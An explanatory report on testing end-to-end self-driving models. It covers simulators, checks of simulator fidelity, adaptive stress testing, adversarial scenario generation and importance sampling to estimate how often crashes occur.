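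No score on these recordings can prove that a car is safe. NAVSIM's 12,000 scenes of four seconds each add up to about 13 hours of driving, or 400 km at 30 km/h. If human drivers injure one person per million kilometres, as in the earlier example, even a perfect result over 400 km is almost no evidence about whether the model would injure fewer. Engineers also cannot convert a collision score of 99.5 into a crash rate, because the scenes were chosen to be difficult and the other road users do not respond to the car.

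## Testing in simulation

In a closed-loop simulator, unlike on a recorded drive, a driving model's own decisions determine what its cameras show next. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the cycle works at Waabi, the self-driving truck company she founded:

1. The simulator generates sensor data for the vehicle's current position.
2. The driving system turns that data into steering and acceleration commands.
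3. A model of the vehicle's physics moves it accordingly.
4. The other road users react, and the cycle repeats, typically for tens of seconds.

A 20-second test at ten cycles a second involves 200 decisions, so an uncorrected drift of 1 centimetre per cycle would leave the car 2 metres out of place.

The simulator also has to reproduce the car's delays. Alpamayo-R1 needs about a tenth of a second to produce a path, and real traffic keeps moving during that time. A simulator that pauses until the path is ready makes the car react faster than it would on the road. Urtasun lists this delay among the reasons simulated and real drives diverge.

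Simulators differ mainly in where the scene comes from. CARLA uses hand-built graphics. Wayve's Ghost Gym and Waabi World start from recordings of real streets. Wayve's GAIA models and the Waymo World Model are generative networks that produce new sensor data.

| Kind of simulator | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built graphics | Engineers control every object and know its exact position | The images look artificial, and somebody has to build everything in them |
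| Reconstruction of recorded drives | The images closely resemble a real street | The images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded route |
| Generative world model | It can show events that no car has recorded | It can produce a convincing scene that is physically wrong |

### CARLA, Bench2Drive and Safe2Drive

CARLA works much like a video game, with ready-made towns, vehicles and weather, and a physics engine that moves the cars. Bench2Drive standardises the routes, the scoring and the way a driving model connects to CARLA. Its driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence. Under CARLA's usual penalties, hitting a pedestrian halves the score, so a car that hits one pedestrian and completes the route without another offence scores 50.

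*Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) added 100 scenarios based on common hazards. In 75, cones or barrels mark out a work zone where lanes close, merge or fork, or where traffic has to follow a diversion. Another 10 involve jaywalkers, including a child who runs out in front of the car. In the remaining 15, a vulnerable road user stays hidden until late, such as a child behind a bus or a worker behind a construction vehicle. Sahu and colleagues ran two published research models, LEAD and SimLingo, without training them further. The scenarios took place in CARLA towns already in the models' training data.

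| | LEAD | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras |
| Driving score on Bench2Drive | 94.70 | 85.07 |
| Driving score on Safe2Drive | 39.95 | 41.00 |
| Work-zone routes with a collision | 36% | 45% |
| Jaywalking routes with a collision | 70% | 50% |
| Hidden-road-user routes with a collision | 60% | 40% |

Both models lost more than half of their score. LEAD scored almost 10 points higher than SimLingo on Bench2Drive, but SimLingo scored 1 point higher on Safe2Drive, a difference too small to mean much over 100 routes. A model can therefore score almost 95 on a standard benchmark and still hit something on more than a third of routes through work zones. As with NAVSIM's deliberately difficult scenes, the scores do not estimate the risk on an ordinary journey.

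The success rates call for more caution because Sahu and colleagues do not define success. LEAD's rate fell from 82.10% to 37% and SimLingo's from 67.27% to 48%. Bench2Drive normally counts a route as a success if the car completes it in time without an offence, which would earn 100 points. By that definition, succeeding on 48% of routes would give SimLingo an average driving score of at least 48, but its average was 41. The driving scores and collision counts are therefore a better guide.

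They also propose a stricter SafeDriving Score, on which LEAD gets 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. It adds penalties for hitting cones, wandering from the lane and failing to slow down in the 20 frames before a collision. These only reduce LEAD's score from 39.95 to 36.88. Most of the remaining drop comes from multiplying by LEAD's comfort score of 0.321, which is the share of short segments in which acceleration, turning and similar measures stayed within set limits. A very low SafeDriving Score can therefore reflect jerky driving more than dangerous driving.

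In one scenario, a child runs across the road on a stormy night and becomes visible 0.65 seconds before SimLingo's car hits them at 35.9 km/h. If the car was already travelling at that speed, it was about 6.5 metres away when the child became visible. Even with the half-second reaction time and the braking used in the earlier pedestrian example, it would have hit the child at more than 30 km/h. SimLingo's main mistake was approaching too fast for what its cameras could show. LEAD had 1.2 seconds after the child became visible, but alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 20.7 km/h.

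Storms at night affected the two models differently. SimLingo hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 routes on stormy nights, compared with 6 of 34 on clear days, while LEAD did so on 7 of 33 and 9 of 34. Sahu and colleagues suggest that lidar and radar may be necessary in poor visibility. That is plausible, but the models differ in much more than their sensors, so retraining LEAD without lidar and radar would be a better test. Bad weather does not explain every failure, since all three of LEAD's routes with a red-light violation were in clear daylight, as were four of SimLingo's six.

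None of these tests measured a commercial system. LEAD and SimLingo are small research networks that learned to drive in CARLA, whereas companies such as Wayve train on large amounts of real driving and use different sensors. A commercial model might handle these work zones well or fail in other ways, and its developer would need to test it to find out. Research models are also hard to compare on real roads. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that recreates real junctions in CARLA, gives two reasons: traffic never repeats exactly, and a model trained in CARLA has to be adapted to a real car's sensors and controls.

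### Rebuilding recorded streets

A reconstruction starts with the recordings from a real drive. In 3D Gaussian splatting, a common method, software represents the street as a huge number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs. It adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the recorded camera positions match the originals. It can then render the street from positions the camera never occupied, so the images change correctly when the driving model steers slightly left.

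Waymo (2026) says reconstructions of recorded drives break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. For example, if the recorded car stayed behind a parked van, the software has no images of the pavement on the far side. The driving model may then brake for a blurred patch that would not exist on the road.

Moving objects add another difficulty, because the software has to separate a cyclist from the street before it can move one without the other. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, Wayve's PRISM-1 does this without labelled data and also tracks objects that change shape. Waabi describes a similar process in which software builds a copy of a scene from sensor data, then adds or removes vehicles to create new scenarios.

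A simulator can produce realistic images without realistic traffic. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driving model openpilot, reports tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that renders reconstructed scenes along the model's own path. In those tests, the other road users repeated their recorded movements, as in NAVSIM, so they did not react to the car, though the car did have to deal with its own steering errors.

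### How GAIA-2 generates a drive

A generative world model doesn't need a reconstruction of the street. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wayve's model generates video for up to five cameras at once. Working with raw pixels would take too much computation, so a separate network, the encoder, first compresses the video. Twenty-four frames of 448 by 960 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contain about 31 million numbers. The encoder compresses these 384-fold, to 80,640 numbers called latents. For every eight frames, it uses 64 numbers to describe each patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A decoder later turns the latents back into video, using neighbouring moments to keep the picture consistent. A distant pedestrian may fill only a small part of one patch, so the compression could blur a detail that the driving model needs.

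The world model itself has 8.4 billion parameters and works entirely with latents. Engineers can control what it generates through conditioning, which means supplying extra inputs that the result should match:

- the car's speed and the curvature of its path
- the position, direction, size and type of other road users, each represented by a three-dimensional box
- the country, weather, time of day, lanes, crossings and traffic lights
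- the position and lens of each camera, so that the same street can be shown as a sports car or a van would record it

Wayve often withheld these inputs at random during training. An engineer can therefore specify only a lorry and heavy rain, for example, and let the network fill in the rest.

GAIA-2 generates the latents by flow matching, the method Alpamayo uses for paths. This takes 50 steps, guided by the conditioning. To continue a drive, GAIA-2 takes the latents for three time steps as context, predicts the next ones, adds them to the context and repeats. The decoder then turns the latents into video.

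Each time step covers eight frames, or about a third of a second at 25 frames a second. In a closed loop, a model that plans ten times a second would have to make about three decisions before it received new images. Russell and colleagues also say that generating video in or near real time still takes a lot of computing power.

Russell and colleagues trained GAIA-2 on about 25 million two-second clips from Britain, the United States and Germany. A 20-second test is ten times as long as these clips, so the network has to build on video it has already generated. They acknowledge that the generated video is sometimes inconsistent, particularly in long or complex scenes. If a cyclist disappears just before the car reaches them, the test can't show whether the car would have given way.

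When Russell and colleagues steered the simulated car towards oncoming traffic, the oncoming vehicle swerved away, although nobody had specified this. The network had evidently learned that road users react to each other. That is useful in a simulator, but ordinary driving data contains few crashes, so a world model could learn that other drivers almost always get out of the way. A reckless driving model would then appear safer than it is.

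Russell and colleagues measured how closely GAIA-2's video resembled real video, how naturally things moved in it, and whether road users appeared inside their bounding boxes. These measures are useful for improving a video generator, but they do not test whether a driving model would brake at the same moment in GAIA-2 as on the road.

### Newer world models

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the model has 15 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GAIA-2, and that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data. GAIA-3 can show the same scene as the cameras of a different vehicle would record it. A company that supplies several carmakers could therefore test one situation on a Nissan and a Mercedes-Benz without repeating the drive.

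Waymo built the Waymo World Model by adapting Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It produces lidar data as well as camera images, and can convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Engineers can change the car's actions, the layout of the scene or, with a written instruction, the weather. For example, they can re-create a junction where the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first.

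Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded street with floating furniture. They show the range of scenes the model can generate, but not whether those scenes are accurate. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

### Comparing simulated and real drives

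The most direct way to validate a simulator is to recreate the first few seconds of a recorded real drive, let the same version of the driving software take over, and compare the simulated path with the real one. Urtasun prefers this to comparing overall statistics, because two sets of drives can contain the same number of hard stops for different reasons. For example, the car might brake for nonexistent pedestrians in simulation and for pieces of tyre on the real motorway.

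Waabi scores the match as

realism = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

It reports a score of 99.7% for Waabi World, and between 99.0% and 99.8% for five example drives. Urtasun calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator is faithful, but she does not say how many drives Waabi compared or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, an error of 0.3% over 500 metres is 1.5 metres. That might be harmless if the truck is that far behind its expected position, but not if it is that far to one side. All five examples are also routine lane changes or merges, so they provide little evidence of how the simulator handles an emergency.

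Engineers therefore have to check that the simulator reproduces the quantity that matters for each test. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunts, such as spinning a car from reverse to face forwards. The largest angle between where the car pointed and where it was travelling was 87.6° in reality and about 85° in simulation. But the simulated peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, and the simulated peak body roll was about a tenth of the real value. The simulator was good enough to predict the rotation but not the risk of tipping over, which was apparent only from comparing the real and simulated data.

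### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Even when a driving model makes the same decision on a real image and its synthetic copy, the match can be misleading because the reasons may differ. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that steers left in both images, but because of a pedestrian in the real one and a road sign in the copy. If engineers removed the sign, the decisions would no longer match.

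To detect this, they looked for the smallest part of each image that would change the network's output if replaced. They then compared these parts in 2,126 matched pairs of real and synthetic images, using three networks, one each for predicting steering, marking the drivable area and marking lane lines. The similarity of the outputs correlated only weakly with the similarity of these parts (−0.21, −0.09 and 0.13).

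Adjusting the images to make the outputs match can make the image areas important to those outputs less similar. In a trial on a single pair, Safaei and colleagues reduced the difference in drivable-area output by 74%, but the difference in the important areas rose by 16%. When they also included the important areas in the adjustment, both measures improved on average across the held-out pairs, though the improvement was very small for lane lines. The experiment used still images, so it does not show how often such mismatches would change a closed-loop drive. The method for finding the important areas also involves random choices, so its results vary.

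### Using an imperfect simulator

A simulator with known errors can still make road tests more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses paired drives to correct the average from a much larger set of simulations. A standard form of the correction is

estimate = R + β(S − Sₚ)

Here R is the average result on the road, Sₚ is the average when engineers simulate those same drives, and S is the average over many more simulations. The number β reflects how strongly the real results follow the simulated ones. Suppose a car leaves an average gap of 1.50 metres when it passes 100 cyclists on the road, and 1.60 metres in the simulated copies. The average over 10,000 further simulations is 1.54 metres. If β is 1, the corrected estimate for the road is 1.50 + (1.54 − 1.60) = 1.44 metres. The simulator adds 10 centimetres to every gap, but this error cancels out.

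The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the two sets of results. With many extra simulations, the variance falls to about 1 − ρ² of the original. *Sim2Val* reports a ρ² of 0.568 for driving scores at junctions in nuPlan, which could make each expensive test worth about 2.3 tests. That experiment did not involve road tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed two seconds of each recorded event from an end-to-end driver's road tests, then simulated the next eight seconds. The correlation was high for measures such as how well the car kept to the centre of its lane.

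This correction works only when the extra simulations contain the same mix of situations as the paired drives. If none of the 100 real drives included a collision, the pairs cannot show whether the simulator predicts collisions correctly. Engineers can test some of the missing situations on a track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose cases in simulation and repeated them on a track with a real car. They concluded that simulation could identify useful track tests and that engineers could systematically measure the differences between simulated and track results. Track tests can use dummies in place of people, but they cannot reproduce a busy London street.

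Developers also need to state where a simulator is valid, much as they define an ODD for a car. A claim for a reconstructed London street might cover dry or wet roads, speeds up to 30 mph and positions within 2 metres of the recorded path. It might include the distance to other road users but not skidding. Paired tests within those limits can support the claim, but a result from a snowstorm would fall outside it. UN rules require evidence that a simulator is credible. The limits are especially important when an algorithm chooses which scenarios to run, because it may pick a case where the simulator is wrong rather than one where the car is unsafe.

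### What Wayve claims for GAIA-3

Wayve says early studies, which EVMagz describes as internal, found that tests in GAIA-3 closely matched real driving results and that the share of synthetic tests it had to reject fell fivefold. James's report does not give a figure for the agreement or the number of drives, and it mentions no release of data from the paired tests. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether GAIA-3 predicted dangerous mistakes or only ordinary driving.

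The fivefold reduction is also hard to interpret without the original rate. A fall from 50% to 10% would matter much more in practice than a fall from 5% to 1%. The reasons for rejection matter too, because if most of the rejected tests contained unusual objects or bad weather, the remaining tests would be easier than the set that engineers intended to run. Wayve could address both points by publishing the rejection rate for each type of scenario and the rules for rejecting a test.

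### Can a world model share the driver's blind spots?

*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), warns against using the same world model to train and test a car. If the model underestimates how easily a car skids in rain, the car may learn to drive too fast. It will then pass a test in the same model, because the simulated tyres still grip the road.

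The problem can also arise when the two networks share only their training data. Suppose a company's fleet has recorded almost no unlit electric scooters at night. The driving model may not recognise one, and the world model may draw a bicycle with lights instead. The driving model handles the bicycle correctly, so engineers see a pass even though the simulation contained no unlit scooter.

GAIA-2 has some closer links to Wayve's other networks. The boxes used in its training came from an object detector that Wayve had retrained on the same dataset, so a road user the detector missed had no box. Engineers can also guide GAIA-2 with a numerical summary of a scene from one of Wayve's driving models, for example to create variations of an overtaking manoeuvre. If the summary leaves out a faint object at the roadside, GAIA-2 cannot recover the object from it. The summary is optional, so this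 concern does not apply to every test.

Simulation can expose many of a driving model's mistakes even when the driving model and the world model share training data, because the two have different tasks. The world model may correctly show a child behind a van, for example, and the driving model may still fail to slow down. Engineers can also place the child exactly where they want, even if such scenes were rare in the training data. They can examine a simulated failure and try to repeat it on a track, but a pass leaves them no specific error to investigate.

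Waymo also addresses this problem by training on a wider range of data. Genie 3 learned from videos of many things that Waymo's cars have never encountered, so its gaps should differ from those in the fleet's data. This helps the model simulate the appearance of rare objects, but it helps less with sensor data and physics. A video of an elephant contains no measurements from Waymo's lidar, so the model has to infer them from other objects. A wider dataset also cannot correct errors in how the model simulates tyre grip if few of the videos show the vehicle's speed and the condition of the road.

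Data held back from training provides a more direct check. Wayve excluded certain regions from GAIA-2's training data and used them for evaluation. This can reveal whether the model has merely memorised particular streets, but it would not reveal a kind of event missing from every region or an error common to all of Wayve's cameras. Paired drives with deliberately unusual objects would be a stronger test, especially if engineers chose the objects after training both networks.

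Comparing different kinds of simulator can also help. CARLA calculates a car's movement from physical equations, so its errors are unlikely to match those of a network trained on video, such as GAIA-3. If a car brakes safely in GAIA-3 but skids in a physics-based simulator, engineers can repeat the test on a wet track to check which result is closer to reality. If the simulators agree, that is reassuring but not conclusive, since the equations may use the wrong value for grip.

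The circularity objection is therefore a strong argument against treating a high score in a company's own world model as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against using that model to find faults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They want independent evaluators to choose the test conditions as well as run the tests, and they want regulators to keep requiring field tests until better methods exist.

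### DriveSafeSim

Wayve and WMG at the University of Warwick are working on this problem in DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government. It follows DriveSafeAI, their project on datasets. According to Zenzic's *DriveSafeSim*, the project aims to demonstrate that simulation tools are credible for training and testing AI-driven vehicles at scale, and to develop a Fidelity Assurance Framework that measures a simulator's accuracy across driving conditions and behaviours. The framework should be general enough to use with other simulators.

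Measuring accuracy separately for each condition and behaviour is sensible because a single realism score would hide differences between them. For instance, GAIA-3 might accurately predict how a car follows traffic in rain but not how it responds to a cyclist at night. The University of Warwick's *Projects and initiatives* says there is still no standard method for measuring the fidelity of synthetic data. It describes a related £500,000 project, with Wayve among the partners, on how such measurements should affect claims about a perception system's reliability.

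Zenzic gives no results for DriveSafeSim. Wayve's involvement gives researchers access to a commercial driving model and simulator, which few outsiders have, but it also creates the same conflict of interest as in DriveSafeAI. WMG could reduce this conflict by choosing some of the paired drives itself and keeping them secret until Wayve had submitted GAIA-3's predictions.

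## Searching for rare failures and attacks

A closed-loop simulator can run almost any scenario, so engineers have to choose which ones are worth running. Ordinary traffic is mostly uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) puts the average American driver's crash rate at about 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, a simulator that copied ordinary traffic at 30 km/h would take about 28,000 hours of simulated driving to produce one crash.

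Engineers look for failures both to repair a driving model and to judge whether it is safe enough. They need examples of what the model gets wrong to repair it, and they can get these by making failures more likely in simulation. Judging safety requires knowing how often the model would fail in ordinary traffic. If engineers deliberately make crashes more likely and see 50 in 1,000 runs, they can't conclude that the model has a 5% crash rate in ordinary traffic.

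### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail in simulation. Researchers first applied it to aircraft collision avoidance, and Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the general method. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

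1. The simulator places the car on the road and a pedestrian near the crossing.
2. The search algorithm chooses a disturbance, which combines a change in the pedestrian's movement with an error in the car's measurements of the pedestrian.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian, gives the car the false measurements and lets it respond.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the car hits the pedestrian or time runs out.
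5. The algorithm adds up its score for the run, adjusts its choices and starts again.

The score has three parts:

- A collision scores 0.
- A run that ends without a collision scores −10,000 − 1,000d, where d is the final distance in metres between the car and the pedestrian.
- Every earlier step scores −log(1 + M), where M measures how unusual the disturbance was.

A run that ends 5 metres from the pedestrian scores −15,000 for the ending, and one that ends 2 metres away scores −12,000, so the algorithm can make progress before it causes a collision. Once it can cause collisions, it improves its score by using more likely disturbances. The engineers' assumptions determine which disturbances count as likely. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian on average holds a steady course, and they say a more realistic model is needed.

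The car in this test used a simple formula for following traffic and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, a weakness the search exploited. Koren and colleagues knew the formula was unsafe and used it to check that the search method worked.

The algorithm does not require access to the driving system's internals, so engineers can also use it on an end-to-end driver. But an end-to-end driver may have no measured pedestrian position to falsify, so engineers would have to disturb the camera images instead, for example by dimming them or dropping frames, or change how other road users move. Lee also describes a version that searches for failures that occur in one system but not another, which could help engineers compare a new software release with the old one.

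### Which crashes are worth finding

The easiest collision to cause may be one no driver could avoid. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tested a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. In all 25 failures the standard method found, the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

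They then rewarded the search for finding failures that differed from earlier ones. Pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 4 the car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed too closely. In another experiment, they accepted only collisions in which the car broke Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules on safe distances and braking. In most of the collisions this search found, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run.

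Filtering crashes by fault can exclude some real mistakes. Under the rules Corso and colleagues used, a car's behavior counts as improper only once a collision is already close. A car that drives too fast for what it can see, as SimLingo did before it hit the child in the storm, might not break a rule until the child appears. Engineers can catch such cases by checking whether a slower approach would have prevented the crash.

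*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on a commercial self-driving truck system from Torc Robotics. The system's planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules, so the results are not evidence about end-to-end driving. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while the search altered the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. More than 2,000 runs with ordinary random errors in that estimate produced no collisions, but a system that crashes once in 1,000 such runs on average would still have about a 14% chance of completing 2,000 without a crash.

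Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. The diffusion-based method starts with 500 random sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a diffusion model to generate similar sequences, and repeats. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required sensor errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the crash. The other five were planner failures, which engineers can investigate.

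Warner and colleagues based the size of the errors on an upper limit for acceptable sensor performance, not on measurements of the truck's sensors. The simulated collisions show what could happen if the sensors were that inaccurate, and more accurate sensors should make such collisions less likely.

### Generating difficult scenes for camera-based models

To test an end-to-end driver, engineers usually need realistic images as well as dangerous movements. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a process with four stages:

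1. Train a simpler copy of the planner that works from the true positions of road users instead of images.
2. Use the copy to find varied ways for another vehicle to endanger the car.
3. Calculate a safe escape for each attack and reject any attack that has none.
4. Render the remaining scenes as realistic video and use them, with the escape paths as the correct answers, to retrain the original planner.

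The copy makes the search practical because engineers can use it to calculate how a small change in the other vehicle's path would affect the planner's response. But the search can also find weaknesses that exist only in the copy, so engineers still have to run each scene on the original model.

Checking whether the car had an escape path is a better test of whether a crash was avoidable than applying a rule about fault. But a calculation that uses every road user's position, including those hidden from view, may find an escape that no driver could have seen in time. If a van hides a cyclist until the last moment, it is unfair to expect the car to have steered away two seconds earlier. The calculation should start when the danger becomes visible, unless the car was already going too fast.

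The attacking vehicle also has to move plausibly. *KG-ASG* (2026) requires movements that are physically possible and fit the traffic rules. *SaFeR* (2026) starts from a model of normal driving, makes dangerous choices more likely, and excludes those that would make a collision inevitable. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), a diffusion model controls one vehicle and reacts to the tested car's movements, so the danger develops during the run. The pedestrians still repeat their recorded movements, as they do in NAVSIM.

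Training on such scenes can help. *CriticalScenes* (2026) turned ordinary recordings into dangerous scenes, each with a path that avoids the collision. After training on them, the research model SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2% on a separate closed-loop test of deliberately dangerous situations. UniAD improved substantially in open-loop tests but only modestly in closed-loop ones. Developers still need a set of failures outside the training data for the final test.

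### Estimating how often failures occur

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that proving a self-driving car correct is infeasible because nobody can fully define "correct". For example, running a red light is normally wrong but may be right if an out-of-control truck is approaching from behind. The paper proposes estimating the probability of danger in ordinary traffic instead.

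The simplest method is to sample ordinary traffic at random and count failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures, and chance typically changes that number by about √(np). The relative error is therefore

√(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

An error of 10% requires enough runs to produce about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that takes 100 million runs.

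Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common and then correcting for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in ordinary traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and F(x) a number that is 1 if the car fails and 0 if it does not. Then

p = Σ F(x)P(x) = Σ F(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The second form is an average over the test scenarios, with each failure multiplied by the weight P(x)/q(x). Engineers can therefore run N scenarios from the test and calculate

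estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose failures occur once in 100 test runs, and each failing scenario is 10,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary traffic. In 10,000 runs, the car fails about 100 times, and each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate in ordinary traffic is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000, or one in a million. With 100 failures, the error is again about 10%, but the test takes 10,000 runs instead of 100 million.

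In practice, the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. They also depend on P(x), so engineers need to know how often drivers cut in or pedestrians run into the road in ordinary traffic. If the traffic model makes sudden cut-ins ten times too rare, the estimated risk from them will be about ten times too low, however many runs the engineers simulate.

### The failure type that nobody sampled

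The test must include every kind of scenario in which the car can fail. Suppose the car truly fails ten times per ten million runs, six times in cut-ins and four times with hidden pedestrians. If the test contains only cut-ins, the estimate will settle at six failures per ten million runs. More runs will narrow the margin of error but won't correct the estimate, so the result will look more reliable than it is.

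A common remedy is to mix some ordinary scenarios into the test, as *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does for a robot that fails about once in 2,800 runs. Every failure is then possible, but the missing ones may still be too rare to find. If 1,000 of the 10,000 runs are ordinary traffic, the expected number of hidden-pedestrian failures among them is only 0.0004.

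In about 2,499 out of 2,500 such tests, no hidden-pedestrian failure occurs and the estimate stays near 0.6 per million. In the remaining test, a single failure with a weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1,000 per million. The average over all 2,500 tests is right, but almost every estimate is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the test produces many failures. Engineers should search separately for new kinds of failure before they rely on an estimated rate.

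### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers so that importance sampling would work in long stretches of traffic. This is hard because the weight for a whole run is the product of the weights for every decision in it. If many vehicles behave abnormally at every step, the products vary enormously and a few runs dominate the estimate.

In this method, the surrounding vehicles normally behave like human drivers in recorded data. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that one chosen vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Suppose human drivers would cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, but the network makes the vehicle do so once in ten. If the vehicle cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 1/1,000. If it does not, the weight is multiplied by about 1.1.

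The network has to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre will be informative, but most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes those moments from the training data and connects the critical ones. In a separate experiment on causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned the task from the remaining 0.7%, while ordinary reinforcement learning failed to learn it from the full data.

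Feng and colleagues compared how many tests ordinary sampling and their own method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% for 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. Ordinary sampling needed 190 million tests and their method about 91,000, roughly 2,100 times fewer. If each test took 15 seconds on one computer, ordinary sampling would take 90 years and their method 16 days. At a simulated German roundabout, their method reduced the number of tests from 8.9 million to 3,760.

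The researchers also checked the estimate against 234 million ordinary simulated drives, and the two agreed within the margin of error. Those drives produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could not have detected a small bias in the estimate. One version of their training process produced a test that underestimated the crash rate, which shows why such a check is necessary.

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two tracks, with software adding virtual traffic around it. The estimates took 156 and 117 tests to reach the precision that ordinary sampling reaches after more than 20 million. Because the other vehicles were virtual, the tests could not measure how well the car would detect real ones. The car used Autoware, an open-source modular stack. The method mainly varies traffic and road layout, so its estimates leave out failures caused by fog or a broken camera. They say they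 could add weather if they had enough data on how often it occurs.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that the general problem comes less from the shape of the long tail than from the combination of very rare events and a huge number of variables, such as weather, road layout and behaviour. Most data then contains almost no information about these rare events. Existing methods for correcting unbalanced training data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to 1, but safety-critical perception can involve ratios above a million to 1. Making a driver safer also makes the remaining failures rarer and harder to learn from.

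They suggest better use of rare data, models that generalise and reason better, and measures that prevent dangerous situations from arising, such as roadside sensors. However, the extra information from these sensors can arrive late and make decisions worse. They also warn that many validation methods still work only for short scenarios with a few moving objects.

### Conditions outside the training data

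Even a precise failure rate applies only to the conditions in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model trained on and those it meets later. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, explain that an unexpected event, such as another car running a red light, can leave a car in a position its policy cannot handle. The car may still be safe then but crash later unless something changes its behaviour.

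*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* measured how a controller performed outside its training conditions. Its developers had reported 90.11% success at turning a reversing car to face the other way, in trials on dry asphalt from one starting condition. The later study ran 1,152 simulated trials that covered every combination of:

- four weather conditions, which also changed the grip of the road
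- four waiting times before the manoeuvre
- four reversing speeds at which the car began to turn
- three angles at which it began to straighten
- day or night
- three lengths of time for which the simulation continued afterwards

The controller completed the turn in 18.7% of trials, but only 16.9% met the study's criteria, which also required the car to have stopped spinning and sliding when normal driving resumed.

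This fall exaggerates the effect of new conditions alone, because many trials also changed two of the controller's own settings, reversing speed and straightening angle, from those that achieved 90.11%. Six of the 12 combinations of these settings never succeeded. The study also gives every combination equal weight, so 16.9% does not estimate success on real roads. The controller performed only one stunt, with no camera input and no traffic.

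No trial succeeded when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, probably because the suspension was still settling. Trials succeeded slightly more often in rain (22.6%) than in clear weather (20.1%). Only 4.9% succeeded in fog, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so fog may not have caused the low rate.

The study also shows why developers need to be careful with coverage, the share of possible conditions that a test includes. Four well-chosen trials could include every value of every parameter but only four of the 1,152 combinations. Straightening later helped at a reversing speed of 10 metres per second but prevented success at 6, so testing each setting separately would have been misleading.

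An automated search that concentrated on the extremes and on the border between success and failure found 181 of the 195 successful combinations in 631 trials. It tried every value of every parameter but missed all 14 successes at the two highest speeds. A search could miss a small group of failures in the same way. Engineers should therefore also test some randomly chosen combinations that the search would have skipped, and report every combination they tested.

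Engineers also need to test sensor faults in combination. A car may handle a dirty front camera in daylight and a delayed radar reading on an empty road, but fail when both faults occur as a cyclist pulls out at dusk. Engineers can introduce these faults in simulation, then repeat a sample of the tests on a track by covering a lens or disconnecting a sensor.

Many conditions change at once in a new city, including lane markings, signs and local driving habits. To test how a model handles these changes, a developer can exclude whole cities from its training, then run the same search with equal effort in familiar and excluded cities. If the search finds three times as many avoidable crashes in the excluded cities, the developer has a reason to delay a launch there, even if the average driving score is similar.

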